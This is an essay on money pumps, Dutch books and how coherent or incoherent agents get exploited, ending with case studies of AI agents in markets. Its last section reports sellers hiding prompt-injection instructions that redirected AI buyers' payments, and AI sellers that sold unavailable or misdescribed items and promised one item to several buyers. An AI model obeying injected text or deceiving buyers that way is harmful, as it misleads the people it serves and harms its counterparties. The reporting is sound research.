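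Preferential gaps also create a problem that involves no trading. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds an apple and which holds an orange, and the left box also holds a cent. Both boxes give the same chance of each fruit, but the left adds a cent, so the principle of Stochastic Dominance requires her to prefer it. But whichever way the coin lands, she doesn't prefer the left box's contents to the right's, so the principle of Statewise Maximality permits her to have no preference. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends Stochastic Dominance against Statewise Maximality.

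*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that if preferences are incomplete over a sufficiently rich range of outcomes, they can't satisfy both Independence and Negative Dominance. Under Negative Dominance, someone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The paper treats this result as a reason to give up Independence.

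### Paying to block one's own later switch

There is a forcing pump for violations of Independence. Someone violates Independence if, for example, she prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Suppose she holds a ticket that depends on a die and a coin. If the die shows 5 or 6, she gets nothing. If it shows 1 to 4, a dealer tosses the coin and pays her $3 million for heads and nothing for tails. The ticket therefore gives her a one-in-three chance of $3 million.

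She knows that the dealer will make these offers:

- Before rolling the die, he will let her pay $100 to cancel his second offer.
- If she hasn't paid and the die shows 1 to 4, he will offer her $1 million in place of the coin toss.

At the second offer, she would take the certain $1 million. So if she refuses to pay the $100, she has a two-in-three chance of $1 million. If she pays, she has a one-in-three chance of $3 million, less the $100. She prefers the second gamble, so she pays the dealer to stop her from switching later. Each column below has a one-in-three chance.

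| Plan | 1 to 4, then heads | 1 to 4, then tails | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | $3,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay $100 in advance | $2,999,900 | −$100 | −$100 |
| Refuse to pay, then switch | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If she pays, she ends up $100 worse off in every state than if she had refused both offers. Gustafsson's argument against preferences like hers does not assume Completeness. But Independence also rules out preferring one option to another and becoming indifferent once the same further chance is mixed into both. His argument against that pattern requires Completeness, as well as Transitivity.

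The best-known violations of Independence, which Maurice Allais described in 1953, need a slightly different pump. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In Gustafsson's pump, a coin toss selects one of these two pairs, and a person with these preferences starts with the option she likes less from that pair. After the toss, she would pay, say, $200 to switch to the other option. But switching however the coin lands gives her the same overall chance of each prize as never switching, and leaves her $200 poorer. Before the toss, she will therefore pay $100 to cancel the offer to switch, although she could have kept her original option for free by declining both to cancel and to switch.

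A chooser can also follow a dominated plan when nobody is trading with her. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, uses an urn from an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. It contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black or yellow, because they know the chance of red. With dollar amounts added, such a person chooses between two options before a coin toss and a draw from the urn:

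- She can take $1 for certain, plus $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if it lands tails and the ball is yellow. Whatever the mix of balls, her chance of the $100 is exactly one in three.
- She can wait for the toss and then choose a $100 bet on red or a different $100 bet with a $2 bonus. The different bet is on black after heads and on yellow after tails.

After the toss she would bet on red, because $2 isn't enough to overcome her dislike of unknown chances. To her, waiting is therefore worth a one-in-three chance of $100, and the first option is worth $1 more, so she takes it. But if she had waited and then bet on black after heads or yellow after tails, she would have been $1 better off in every state.

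### Sticking to a plan

Each of these people would avoid the loss by making a plan and carrying it out. The ticket holder could decide at the start to refuse both offers. If the die then showed 1 to 4, she would turn down the certain $1 million, even though she would have taken it if offered the same choice on its own. This is resolute choice, which Edward McClennen described as cooperation between a person's present and future selves.

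A resolute chooser must let options that are no longer available influence her decisions. Mark Machina defended doing so with the example of a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than simply choose. After the coin lands in Abigail's favour, the mother prefers to give Abigail the treat, apparently because of what might have happened. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from giving it to her without one. The mother therefore need not care about options that are no longer available.

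He distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments. His objections depend on what the ticket holder is supposed to be thinking when the dealer offers her the $1 million:

- She may still prefer the $1 million, all things considered. In that case she turns it down against her own preference, which he regards as irrational.
- Her plan may have changed her preferences, which concedes the point, as it did for the candidate with cyclic preferences.
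- Her plan may have made her unable to accept, like Odysseus tied to the mast. But being able to tie herself down is an extra option that the original problem didn't include, and the dealer could make it too expensive to use.
- She may care about keeping to her plans, or about not being pumped, for its own sake. Gustafsson asks why she should, since her reasons for making the plan no longer apply and the lost opportunity is a sunk cost.

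A milder approach is to stick to a plan unless one prefers to abandon it. Like Thornley's policy, this can protect someone with a preferential gap, because they don't prefer to abandon the plan. It doesn't help the ticket holder, who strictly prefers the $1 million.

These objections are about whether resolute choice is rational, but a person who sticks to her plan keeps her $100 whether or not it is. Jaffray is more concerned with whether people can choose this way. A person's successive selves have some reason to cooperate, because they share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another. But comparing all available plans at the start can take too much computation, even in medium-sized problems.

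Jaffray therefore considers a weaker commitment, in which each self need only choose steps that belong to at least one undominated plan. This prevents money pumps, which Jaffray defines as cases where a person pays to return to an earlier position. But an agent immune to money pumps in this sense can still follow a dominated plan, because steps from different undominated plans can combine into a dominated one. Jaffray constructs an example in which this happens.

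### A penny to remove any risk

The person who won't accept any chance of death for a second candy bar violates Continuity. Suppose she prefers two bars minus a penny to one bar. She prefers one bar to any gamble between two bars and death, so she also prefers two bars minus a penny to any such gamble. She will therefore pay a penny to swap a gamble with a 10% chance of death for two bars for certain, and she will pay the same amount if the chance is 1% or 0.1%.

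Most people would pay a penny to avoid any of these risks. Unlike them, she would still pay it however small the risk became. The smaller the risk, the more likely it is that her penny makes no difference. With a 10% risk, she would have survived anyway 90% of the time, and with a 0.1% risk, 99.9% of the time.

Bales calls this quasi-exploitation because the loss isn't guaranteed. However small the risk, the penny might save her life. He concludes that nobody has given an exploitation argument for Continuity. Gustafsson also describes a rule that ranks gambles by their chance of the worst outcome and settles ties by their chance of the next worst. An agent that follows this rule violates Continuity but satisfies the other three axioms, and no money pump can lead it to a sure loss.

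Continuity also rules out the opposite pattern, in which someone pays a fixed sum for any chance of a great prize, however small. Gustafsson finds it compelling that rational people would avoid this, but admits that this principle may be less plausible than the one against paying for what one could keep for free. If someone values the prize infinitely more than what she has, paying for a tiny chance of it may make sense. But she should then be willing to pay any finite sum for that chance, which he considers fanatical.

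Such a buyer may still be hard to cheat. Bales imagines a stranger who promises an agent infinite value in return for £100. The agent would have to consider that the stranger might be lying and that there might be a better way to pursue infinite value with £100. Bales thinks there probably is a better way, so even an agent that violates Continuity could refuse.

| Axiom violated | Kind of loss | Forced or permitted? | How the agent could escape |
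|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A souring of what it could have kept | Permitted; forced only if it is cautious and ignores what it has turned down | Compare whole plans and remember rejected options, without acting against any preference |
| Transitivity, with cyclic preferences | A souring of what it could have kept | Forced if it looks ahead and follows its preferences at each offer | Stick to a plan of refusing every offer |
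| Independence | A souring of what it could have kept, in every state | Forced if it looks ahead and follows its preferences at each offer | Stick to a plan, against its later preferences |
| Continuity | A fixed payment that will very probably make no difference | The payment is forced, but the loss is only probable | Refuse to pay, against its preferences |

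## What an adversary needs in order to profit

Each test so far is a search for bets or trades that an agent would accept and lose by. Finding some shows that the agent is exploitable, but it doesn't show that anyone has made money from it. The dean's offers to the candidate with cyclic preferences show what else an adversary needs in order to profit.

### From exploitable to exploited

In the Upfront Money Pump, the candidate pays $20 to keep the full professorship because he predicts that he would otherwise trade it for the associate professorship. The dean collects the $20 only under several conditions:

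- He must know the candidate's preferences, including the direction of the cycle. Suppose he gets it backwards and plans to offer the assistant post before the associate one. The candidate would refuse the associate post at the last offer and accept the assistant post at the offer before. He prefers that post to paying, so he refuses to pay. The dean collects nothing and has to provide a salary that is $1,000 higher.
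- He must hold the goods. If the candidate knew that the dean had no associate post to give, he would expect to end up with the assistant post and would keep his $20.
- He must control the offers. Suppose a second dean will afterwards swap any contract for the full professorship, free. Working backward, the candidate now expects to end up with the assistant post if he doesn't pay, so he doesn't pay.
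- He must gain more than he spends. The most coherent language model in Andrews and Sarkar's study would have given a bookmaker a sure profit of about 21 cents per $100 staked. If the bookmaker paid a 1% fee on each stake, the scheme would lose 79 cents.
- The candidate must accept, which he won't do if he regulates himself or sticks to a plan of refusing.
- The candidate must not learn. A single payment doesn't depend on this, but a dean who wants $20 every week needs someone who never changes his preferences or his way of choosing.

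### Why a fair test keeps the adversary ignorant

Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 that a tossed coin has landed heads. A bookmaker who has seen the coin sells her, for 50 cents, a ticket that would pay $1 if it had landed the other way. She loses 50 cents however the coin landed, although her credences are coherent. Anyone who is uncertain about anything could be exploited like this, so this kind of exploitation can't separate coherent agents from incoherent ones. Gustafsson therefore doesn't let the exploiter rely on knowledge the agent lacks about what will happen.

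He also mentions a different condition, proposed by Briggs, that the exploiter must behave as the agent expects. The walker didn't expect the bookmaker to choose a ticket by looking at the coin. If she had, she would have inferred from the offer of a ticket on heads that the coin had landed tails, and refused it. Briggs's condition could allow an adversary to know more than the agent, as long as the agent knows how the adversary uses that knowledge.

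Real adversaries satisfy neither condition. A test of whether an agent is coherent must restrict the adversary, but predicting how much the agent will lose requires considering everything the adversary knows.

### Exploiting a coherent agent

The bookmaker who saw the coin and the dealer with the forged painting both had better information. An adversary can get the same advantage by lying to someone who has good reason to trust him.

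An adversary can also profit by making threats. A shopkeeper who believes that a man will break her $2,000 window unless she pays him $500 does better by paying, and paying violates no axiom. Bargaining power can be as effective. The only seller of water in a desert can charge a thirsty traveller $10,000 for a bottle, and the traveller will rationally buy it.

In these last two cases, whether someone has lost depends on what we compare the outcome with. The shopkeeper is better off than if she had refused, but worse off than if the man had never come. The traveller is better off than if she had never met the seller, and has lost only compared with what she would have paid if there had been two sellers. The baseline used here for adversarial exploitation is her position without the trade, so on that baseline nobody has exploited her.

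*Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson 2018) gives an example that combines bargaining power with a false belief. A man thinks eating an apple will save his life, so he values an apple at $10 million. His mistake costs him nothing, because he pays the same market price as everyone else. But if he thinks only one farm's apples will save him, and the farmer knows this, the farmer can charge him almost $10 million. His credences can be coherent in both cases.

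### Incoherence with nobody to collect

An incoherent agent may never meet anyone who satisfies the conditions above, but it can still lose without an exploiter. Suppose a tenant prefers flat A to flat B, B to C, and C to A. She considers each vacancy on its own and does her own moving. Each month, one of the two flats she isn't living in becomes vacant at random. She prefers exactly one of those two to her own, so on average she moves every second month. After about six months, she has gone to the effort of moving three times and is back in her original flat.

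Nobody chose the order of the vacancies, and nobody gained from her work. A landlord who wanted to wear her out could offer her a flat she prefers to her current one every month, and after three months she would be back in the first. In this case an adversary would only double the speed of a loss that chance produces anyway. Other losses require a sequence of offers so exact that it is unlikely to occur by chance.

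Gustafsson's argument is about rationality and doesn't depend on how likely anyone is to meet a money pump, so we can't use it to estimate the tenant's losses.

### Traders with limited time to think

The bookmaker in de Finetti's theorem can find any Dutch book that exists. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines exploitation for traders with limited time to compute.

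People can be uncertain about logic and mathematics. For example, a person may know how to calculate the 87,653rd digit of π without knowing whether it is a 7. If it is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, so the laws of probability require her to be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. No reasoner with limited time can meet this standard for every mathematical claim.

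Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's credences as prices that change from day to day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A separate process gradually proves theorems. Each day, a trader can buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices. The trader must be efficiently computable, meaning the time needed to work out each day's orders grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days elapsed.

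"Logical Induction" values a trader's holdings on any day under every assignment of truth and falsehood to sentences that fits the theorems proved so far. Each assignment gives a possible net worth. A trader exploits the reasoner if these possible net worths, across all days, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

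Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader's lowest possible net worth is −$4.50, after nine purchases, when the shares might all be worthless. On day 10, each of the ten shares is worth $1, so the trader is $5 up. The gain then grows by 50 cents a day forever, so the trader exploits the reasoner.

But if the reasoner raises the price to $1 on day 1,000, the trader's gain stops at about $500, so by this definition nobody has exploited the reasoner. The criterion permits any finite loss, including one large enough to bankrupt a person.

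It also counts gains that nobody has received in cash. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each, for $5 in all. If a proof then appears that at least one of the sentences is true, the shares are worth at least $10 together. The trader has then gained at least $5, even if nobody can ever prove which sentence is true. A real trader would need to find a buyer for the shares to turn that gain into cash.

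Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable reasoner can meet the criterion, and that any such reasoner's prices converge. If a price kept moving from below 40 cents to above 60 cents and back, a trader could buy low and sell high each time, gaining at least 20 cents per round, and the total profit would grow without limit. The limiting prices are coherent, but the prices on a particular day need not be.

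The reasoner that Garrabrant and colleagues construct is incoherent every day, because on any given day it gives credence 0 to all but finitely many sentences. Anyone who finds a tautology it has not yet considered can get, for nothing, a ticket that pays $1 if the tautology is true. But no efficient method of generating such tautologies keeps working, because the reasoner learns to give high credence to the sentences the method produces. Efficient traders can therefore take some of its money but can't exploit it in the sense of the definition. A trader with more computing time might be able to. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical, and their result doesn't give a useful limit on how much the reasoner loses before it learns.

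### Bookmakers who can combine only a few claims

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, instead limits which bets the bookmaker can combine. At level k, the bookmaker can combine bets on at most k propositions, and those propositions must form an instance of a listed rule of inference. For example, one rule connects a claim with its negation, and another connects two claims with their conjunction.

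Suppose someone gives each of three horses a 0.5 chance of winning a race that at most one of them can win, and the listed rules cover sets of two or three rival horses. A bookmaker limited to two propositions can't make a sure profit, because credences of 0.5 in any two of the horses are coherent. A bookmaker who can use three sells the person a third of a $1 ticket on each horse. The tickets bring in 50 cents and pay out at most 33 cents, which guarantees the bookmaker a profit of about 17 cents.

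Each bookmaker's profit equals the largest violation within a set that the bookmaker is allowed to use:

> profit at level k = max over permitted sets S of (distance from the credences on S to the nearest coherent credences on S)

The distance is again the largest change to any single credence. The credences for the three horses add up to 1.5 and must fall to 1, so the distance is 1/6. To prove the formula, Dragonevskiy applies the result for an unlimited bookmaker to each permitted set separately and takes the largest value.

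For any fixed k, a computer can check all the permitted sets in polynomial time. Checking whether a whole set of credences is coherent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. An agent's credences may therefore contain a large violation that no bookmaker it meets can find. The agent has little reason to fear such bookmakers once it has removed the small violations they can find.

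A bookmaker may need only one proposition if it can choose how to ask about it. Suppose a language model is trained on texts by two equally common authors who disagree about some claim and tend to write in different styles. If the author who asserts the claim wrote 70% of the texts in the first style and 30% of those in the second, a model that predicts the texts perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.7 in the first style and 0.3 in the second. A bookmaker can use the first style to sell the model a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 70 cents, then use the second to buy the ticket back for 30 cents. The payouts cancel, and the bookmaker keeps 40 cents.

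Dragonevskiy considers the objection that the model is right to treat style as evidence. The objection holds for the texts the model learned from, where style indicates who is writing. But a questioner using the model can pick either style, and that choice carries no information about the claim. The model loses because the adversary controls something that used to be evidence. More training data of the same kind won't fix this, since the training never compares the model's answers across styles.

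Dragonevskiy also trained a small model against a bookmaker of this kind. The sure profit from bets on claims and their negations fell to roughly a hundredth of its original size, but half of the runs ended with uninformative answers. Adding a penalty for poor calibration solved that problem without reducing the model's accuracy on its tasks. An adversary that repeatedly reveals the same weakness can therefore end up removing it, if someone uses the losses to retrain the model.

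### A seller who predicts the buyer

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe an adversary who profits by predicting a buyer's choice. He lets her buy box A for $1, box B for $1, or neither. She knows that he has already predicted her choice and put $3 in each box he expected her not to buy.

Suppose she follows causal decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the option whose effects have the highest expected utility. Her choice can't affect what is already in the boxes. Let a and b be her credences that the seller predicted she would buy A and B. The expected values of her options are:

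> buying A: 3(1 − a) − 1 = 2 − 3a
>
> buying B: 3(1 − b) − 1 = 2 − 3b
>
> buying neither: 0

Since a and b can't add up to more than 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or less. At least one box therefore has an expected value of 50 cents or more, so she buys a box.

If the seller's predictions are right 75% of the time, the box she buys contains $3 only 25% of the time, and she loses an average of 25 cents per purchase (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). The seller makes money on average from such buyers whenever his accuracy is above two thirds. The buyer still gains $2 whenever he predicts wrongly, so this is exploitation without a sure loss. It can happen even if her credences and preferences are coherent.

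Schwarz's *More troublesome sequential choices* describes Oesterheld and Conitzer's second version, which makes the loss certain. Before the boxes appear, the buyer may pay 20 cents to avoid being offered them. At that stage, she can predict that she would buy a box, and she knows how often the seller is right about such purchases.

| What she does | Result |
|---|---|
| Pays the fee | Loses 20 cents for certain |
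| Refuses the fee, then buys a box | Loses 25 cents on average |
| Refuses the fee, then buys neither box | Loses nothing |

She doesn't expect to follow the plan in the last row, so she pays the fee. Like the candidate who pays to keep his professorship, she ends up with a worse version of what she could have kept by refusing every offer.

A defender of causal decision theory could object that the seller knows which box is empty and the buyer doesn't. The first version is therefore not a fair test by Gustafsson's condition, but it seems to meet Briggs's condition, because the buyer knows how the seller uses his prediction. The objection is also weaker against the second version, in which the buyer knowingly pays 20 cents and the contents of the boxes never matter.

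Another causalist reply is that each of the buyer's choices is the best available at the time, and that she loses only because she can't bind herself to refuse the boxes. Arntzenius and colleagues defended Eve in the same way. Even if this reply shows that the buyer is rational, she still loses money to the seller.

Other replies challenge the seller's ability to profit. If the buyer tosses a fair coin to choose a box and the seller can't predict the toss, the box she buys contains $3 at least half the time, so she gains at least 50 cents on average. But the seller could leave both boxes empty whenever he expects her to toss a coin.

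A more basic doubt is whether such a seller could exist. As the buyer leans towards choosing A, she becomes more confident that A is empty, which makes B look better. Leaning towards B then makes A look better in the same way. It isn't obvious that anyone could reliably predict what she will finally choose. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) raises but doesn't settle the question of whether the adversarial offer is unrealisable.

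Evidential decision theory, the main rival, evaluates an option by how things would probably turn out given that the agent chooses it. An agent who follows this theory would refuse the boxes, because buying a box is evidence that it is empty. But *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a different predictor, an AI system that trades shares, which can take money from such an agent.

Suppose a scandal would cost the agent $1 billion. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly, asks it for $100 million. The researcher sends this request only if there is a scandal or the agent will pay, but not both. Once the agent receives the request, it can therefore infer that there is no scandal if it pays and that there is one if it refuses. It prefers losing $100 million to losing $1 billion, so it pays. But because it would pay, the researcher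 sends the request only when there is no scandal, so the payment prevents no loss. The researcher gets the money without making a false statement or threatening harm.

### When exploiters compete

The man who thought any apple would save his life paid the ordinary price because sellers competed for customers. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a similar result about Dutch books. In their model of a competitive market, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with, even if her preferences change over time and she is wrong about how they will change.

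Laibson's worked example has a consumer who owns 3 units of food for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. Today she ranks amounts x, y and z for the three days by

> ln x + ½(ln y + ln z)

She gives the last two days equal weight and expects to go on doing so. But when tomorrow comes, she will give that day full weight and the last day only half. A trader with no competitors can exploit this mistake, while competing traders can't:

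| | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After today's trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After tomorrow's trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

Each trade with the single trader leaves her no worse off by her preferences at the time. But she ends up with less food on every day, and the trader keeps about a third of a unit in all. If another trader offered her slightly more, she would trade with him instead. Traders would keep outbidding each other until food for one day exchanged one for one with food for another. She would still change her mind, but she could trade back without losing anything.

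The theorem applies only to preferences that are separable over time, meaning that the value of food on one day doesn't depend on how much the consumer eats on another. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* proposes an alternative to this requirement. In Laibson's example, the consumer has a utility function on each day, so her preferences at any one time are transitive. The example therefore doesn't show what competition would do for the candidate, whose preferences are cyclic even at a single moment.

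The result also depends on trading being free. In *Safety in Markets*, an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) conclude that when trades have costs, Dutch books are plausible only for people who misjudge their own future behaviour. The consumer in the example would end up with her original food minus the cost of two trades.

Competition doesn't prevent every bad outcome either. Suppose she starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units of food for the three days and correctly predicts her future preferences. In the competitive market she ends up with 3, 2 and 1. Her preferences on each day rank this below her original allocation, although nobody has taken any food from her and the total is still 6 units. She would like to keep the original allocation, but she knows that tomorrow she would trade some of the last day's food for more food that day, so she moves some of that food to today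 first.

Hidden charges can also survive competition. Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to run, and half of the customers pay $60 in fees that they didn't foresee. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $70, so the unwary customers pay $130 and the others pay $70. A rival bank could advertise a $100 account with no hidden fees and warn people about the fees elsewhere. But customers who understood the warning would do better to keep their $70 accounts and avoid the fees, if avoiding them took less than $30 worth of effort. Laibson calls this the curse of education. The banks make no profit here, and the customers who avoid the fees gain at the expense of those who don't.

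Etchart raised an objection to money pumps that resembles Laibson and Yariv's argument, suggesting that competition among exploiters would drive down the price they could charge. Gustafsson replies that each exploiter would make less, but the victims would still lose their money. He is right if the exploiters take turns with the same victim, because ten deans who each collect $2 cost the candidate as much as one who collects $20. But his reply fails if they compete to make the same trade and the victim needs it only once. The consumer in Laibson's example then loses nothing, though a candidate with cyclic preferences might still pay a small sum. Any payment is enough for Gustafsson's argument about rationality, but a prediction that the candidate will be ruined requires large or repeated payments.

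Etchart also suggested that most people are inconsistent themselves and so wouldn't do to others what they wouldn't want done to them. Gustafsson points out that this offers no protection against exploiters who are consistent or who don't follow the golden rule.

According to Laibson, economists use Dutch books to rule out unusual preferences in two ways. Some argue that people with such preferences would go bankrupt and stop mattering to the economy. Others argue that people rarely make trades that impoverish them, so the preferences behind such trades must be rare too. If competition protects people with these preferences, neither argument works, and the absence of visible exploitation doesn't show that people in the market have consistent preferences.

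## Cases in which people and AI agents were exploited

Besides looking for exploitation in markets, researchers can trade with inconsistent people themselves or calculate what a trader could have taken from those people. With AI agents, researchers have mostly let customers, sellers and opponents try any tactic that might work.

### Trading against reversed preferences

People often choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected, which psychologists call preference reversal. Suppose a woman would rather have a 90% chance of $10 than a 10% chance of $90, but values the first gamble at $7 and the second at $10. If she will buy and sell at those prices, a trader can sell her the riskier gamble for $10, let her swap it for the safer one, and buy that from her for $7. She again has no gamble and is $3 poorer, so this is both a money pump and adversarial exploitation.

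Chu and Chu (1990) traded against people with preference reversals until the reversals faded (*The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*). Such a trader doesn't have to lie or know more about the gambles than they do, so their losses come from their inconsistent preferences.

Preference reversals also fade when nobody runs a money pump, so the losses may not have been what stopped them. In one experiment with repeated auctions, people showed the usual reversals in the first round, but after five rounds their bids generally agreed with their choices. In another, the reversals disappeared when people watched a series of gambles play out before choosing. If feedback is enough to stop reversals, an exploiter may not have long to profit from them.

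### What a trader could have taken from shoppers

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, calculated how much money someone could extract from shoppers whose purchases don't fit any stable ranking. Suppose a shopper buys coffee and tea in two months when the prices per packet are different:

| | Coffee | Tea | She buys | Cost | The other month's basket would have cost |
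|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | $2 | $1 | 3 coffee, 1 tea | $7 | $5 |
| Month 2 | $1 | $2 | 1 coffee, 3 tea | $7 | $5 |

Each month she passes over a cheaper basket, which she buys in the other month for more. If she always prefers more to less, no fixed preferences explain both purchases. If the prices kept alternating, a trader could buy each basket when it cost $5 and sell it to her when she would pay $7, making $4 on the pair. If coffee and tea don't spoil, her plan is dominated even without the trader, because buying the two baskets in the opposite order would have got her the same eight packets for $10 instead of $14.

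The money pump index is the trader's profit as a share of what the shopper spent, here $4 out of $14, or 29%. For a cycle of n purchases it is

> Σ pₖ · (xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ · xₖ

where xₖ is the basket she bought at prices pₖ, and the basket after the last one is the first.

Echenique and colleagues applied the index to the food purchases of 494 households at four American grocery stores between 1991 and 1993. They divided the two years into 26 four-week periods and found inconsistent purchases in 396 households. The average index was about 6%, or roughly $12.80 of the $213 that a household spent on food in an average month. Older, poorer and less educated households had higher values.

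Echenique and colleagues call the trader "a fictional character". Nobody took this money from the households, so the study measures how exploitable they were. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) also treats the extractable sum as a measure of how far a consumer departs from maximising a stable utility function.

The households may not have been inconsistent. The data recorded shelf prices, but some shoppers paid less because they had coupons. Echenique and colleagues tested whether price errors as variable as the coupon discounts could explain the violations, and they could not rule this out for any of them. They acknowledge that the test is biased towards this result, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, it rejected this explanation in only about 5% of cases. A change in taste could also look like inconsistency, but Echenique and colleagues found no sign of this when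 they compared ice-cream purchases across seasons.

With 26 periods there are more than 10²⁵ possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues calculated the index using only those with up to four purchases. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations: a Comment* that finding a household's mean or median index is computationally hard. This difficulty matters less to a trader, who needs only one profitable cycle. Comparing purchases two at a time was enough to find one for 395 of the 396 households.

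### A shopkeeper that could not refuse a discount

In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom tried to take advantage of the model.

The first phase lasted about a month and used Claude Sonnet 3.7, with instructions to make a profit. Anthropic reports that customers talked the model into giving them numerous discount codes, and that it let others reduce their prices based on those codes. The model gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. It also quoted prices for metal cubes without researching their cost, then sold them at a loss. When someone offered it $100 for six cans of a soft drink that sells online for $15, it only promised to keep the request in mind.

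The second phase used newer Claude models and better tools. The shopkeeper could now see what it had paid for its stock, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. A second model, acting as chief executive, cut discounts by about 80% and halved the number of giveaways. But it also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, and Anthropic suspects that the business started to make money despite this chief executive. Employees also tried new tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars for less than the market price. One employee convinced the shopkeeper, without any evidence, that part of the organisation had voted for a particular name for the chief executive.

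This is adversarial exploitation, but it came from persuasion and poor judgement. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them do business like a friend who wants to be nice. If an agent cares more about pleasing customers than about profit, giving a discount leaves the owner who wanted a profit worse off, but not the agent, judged by its own preferences.

The model came closest to inconsistency when it announced that it would stop offering discount codes, then resumed within days. But Anthropic says that learning and memory were substantial problems in the first phase, so the model may have lost track of its decision. To show that the model's preferences were cyclic, a customer would have had to buy a cube, sell it back for more and buy it again at the original price. Neither report describes anyone doing this.

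### Buyers who met dishonest sellers

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which AI agents order meals or hire contractors from businesses that other agents run. Most of the team worked at Microsoft. A buyer's score is the value of having the whole request met, minus the price:

> utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. The value is twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $10 on average, the value is $20, so an agent that pays $11 for a complete match gains $9. If it pays $11 to a restaurant without the outdoor seating its customer wanted, fit is 0 and it loses the full $11.

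Some sellers put manipulative text in their business descriptions, such as false awards, invented reviews, or warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, hiding instructions to the buying agent in the text it read. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the tactics, although Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the strongest injection. Against GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models, prompt injection often redirected every payment to the manipulative seller.

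This is also adversarial exploitation. A coherent agent can believe the food-poisoning warning, just as a coherent buyer can be fooled by the forged painting. Prompt injection works if the agent mistakes a seller's text for its user's instructions, which can happen even if its preferences are coherent.

The agents also made poor choices when nobody was manipulating them. Every model favoured the first offer it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. When the number of search results in the restaurant market rose from three to 100, total consumer utility fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. An agent that accepts the first offer when it knows of a cheaper complete match has chosen a dominated option. But most of the models contacted only a few of the businesses they found, so many of these losses may have come from poor searching.

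The bias resembles inconsistent preferences, since an agent that buys from whichever of A and B makes an offer first has no stable preference between them. But if the offers are equally good, the agent loses nothing. And because each agent was making a purchase, not a series of swaps, no seller could get it to trade in a cycle.

A newer test, which Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *BazaarBench*, describe, simulates a second-hand market with 100 agents. After 30 simulated days, the researchers handed 20 of the agents to the model they wanted to test and continued for another week. They did this with five models, under ordinary instructions and under instructions to exploit other traders. They then counted how many of the tested sellers' deals went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had claimed:

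| Tested model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to exploit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

The instructions to exploit also raised the sellers' average weekly earnings from $20 to $33, mostly through sales of items they had never held. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the earnings, assuming that any inspection would have exposed the problem and led the buyer to refuse the item. Under that assumption, earnings rose only from $17.65 to $18.18, so almost all the extra profit depended on buyers having false information.

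The sellers' own behavior comes closer to incoherence. Even under ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer, and setting sales targets and deadlines raised the number of attempts from 71 to 107. Each promise may look reasonable on its own, like each bet in a Dutch book, but the seller can't keep them all. The loss falls on the buyer who doesn't get the item rather than on the seller.

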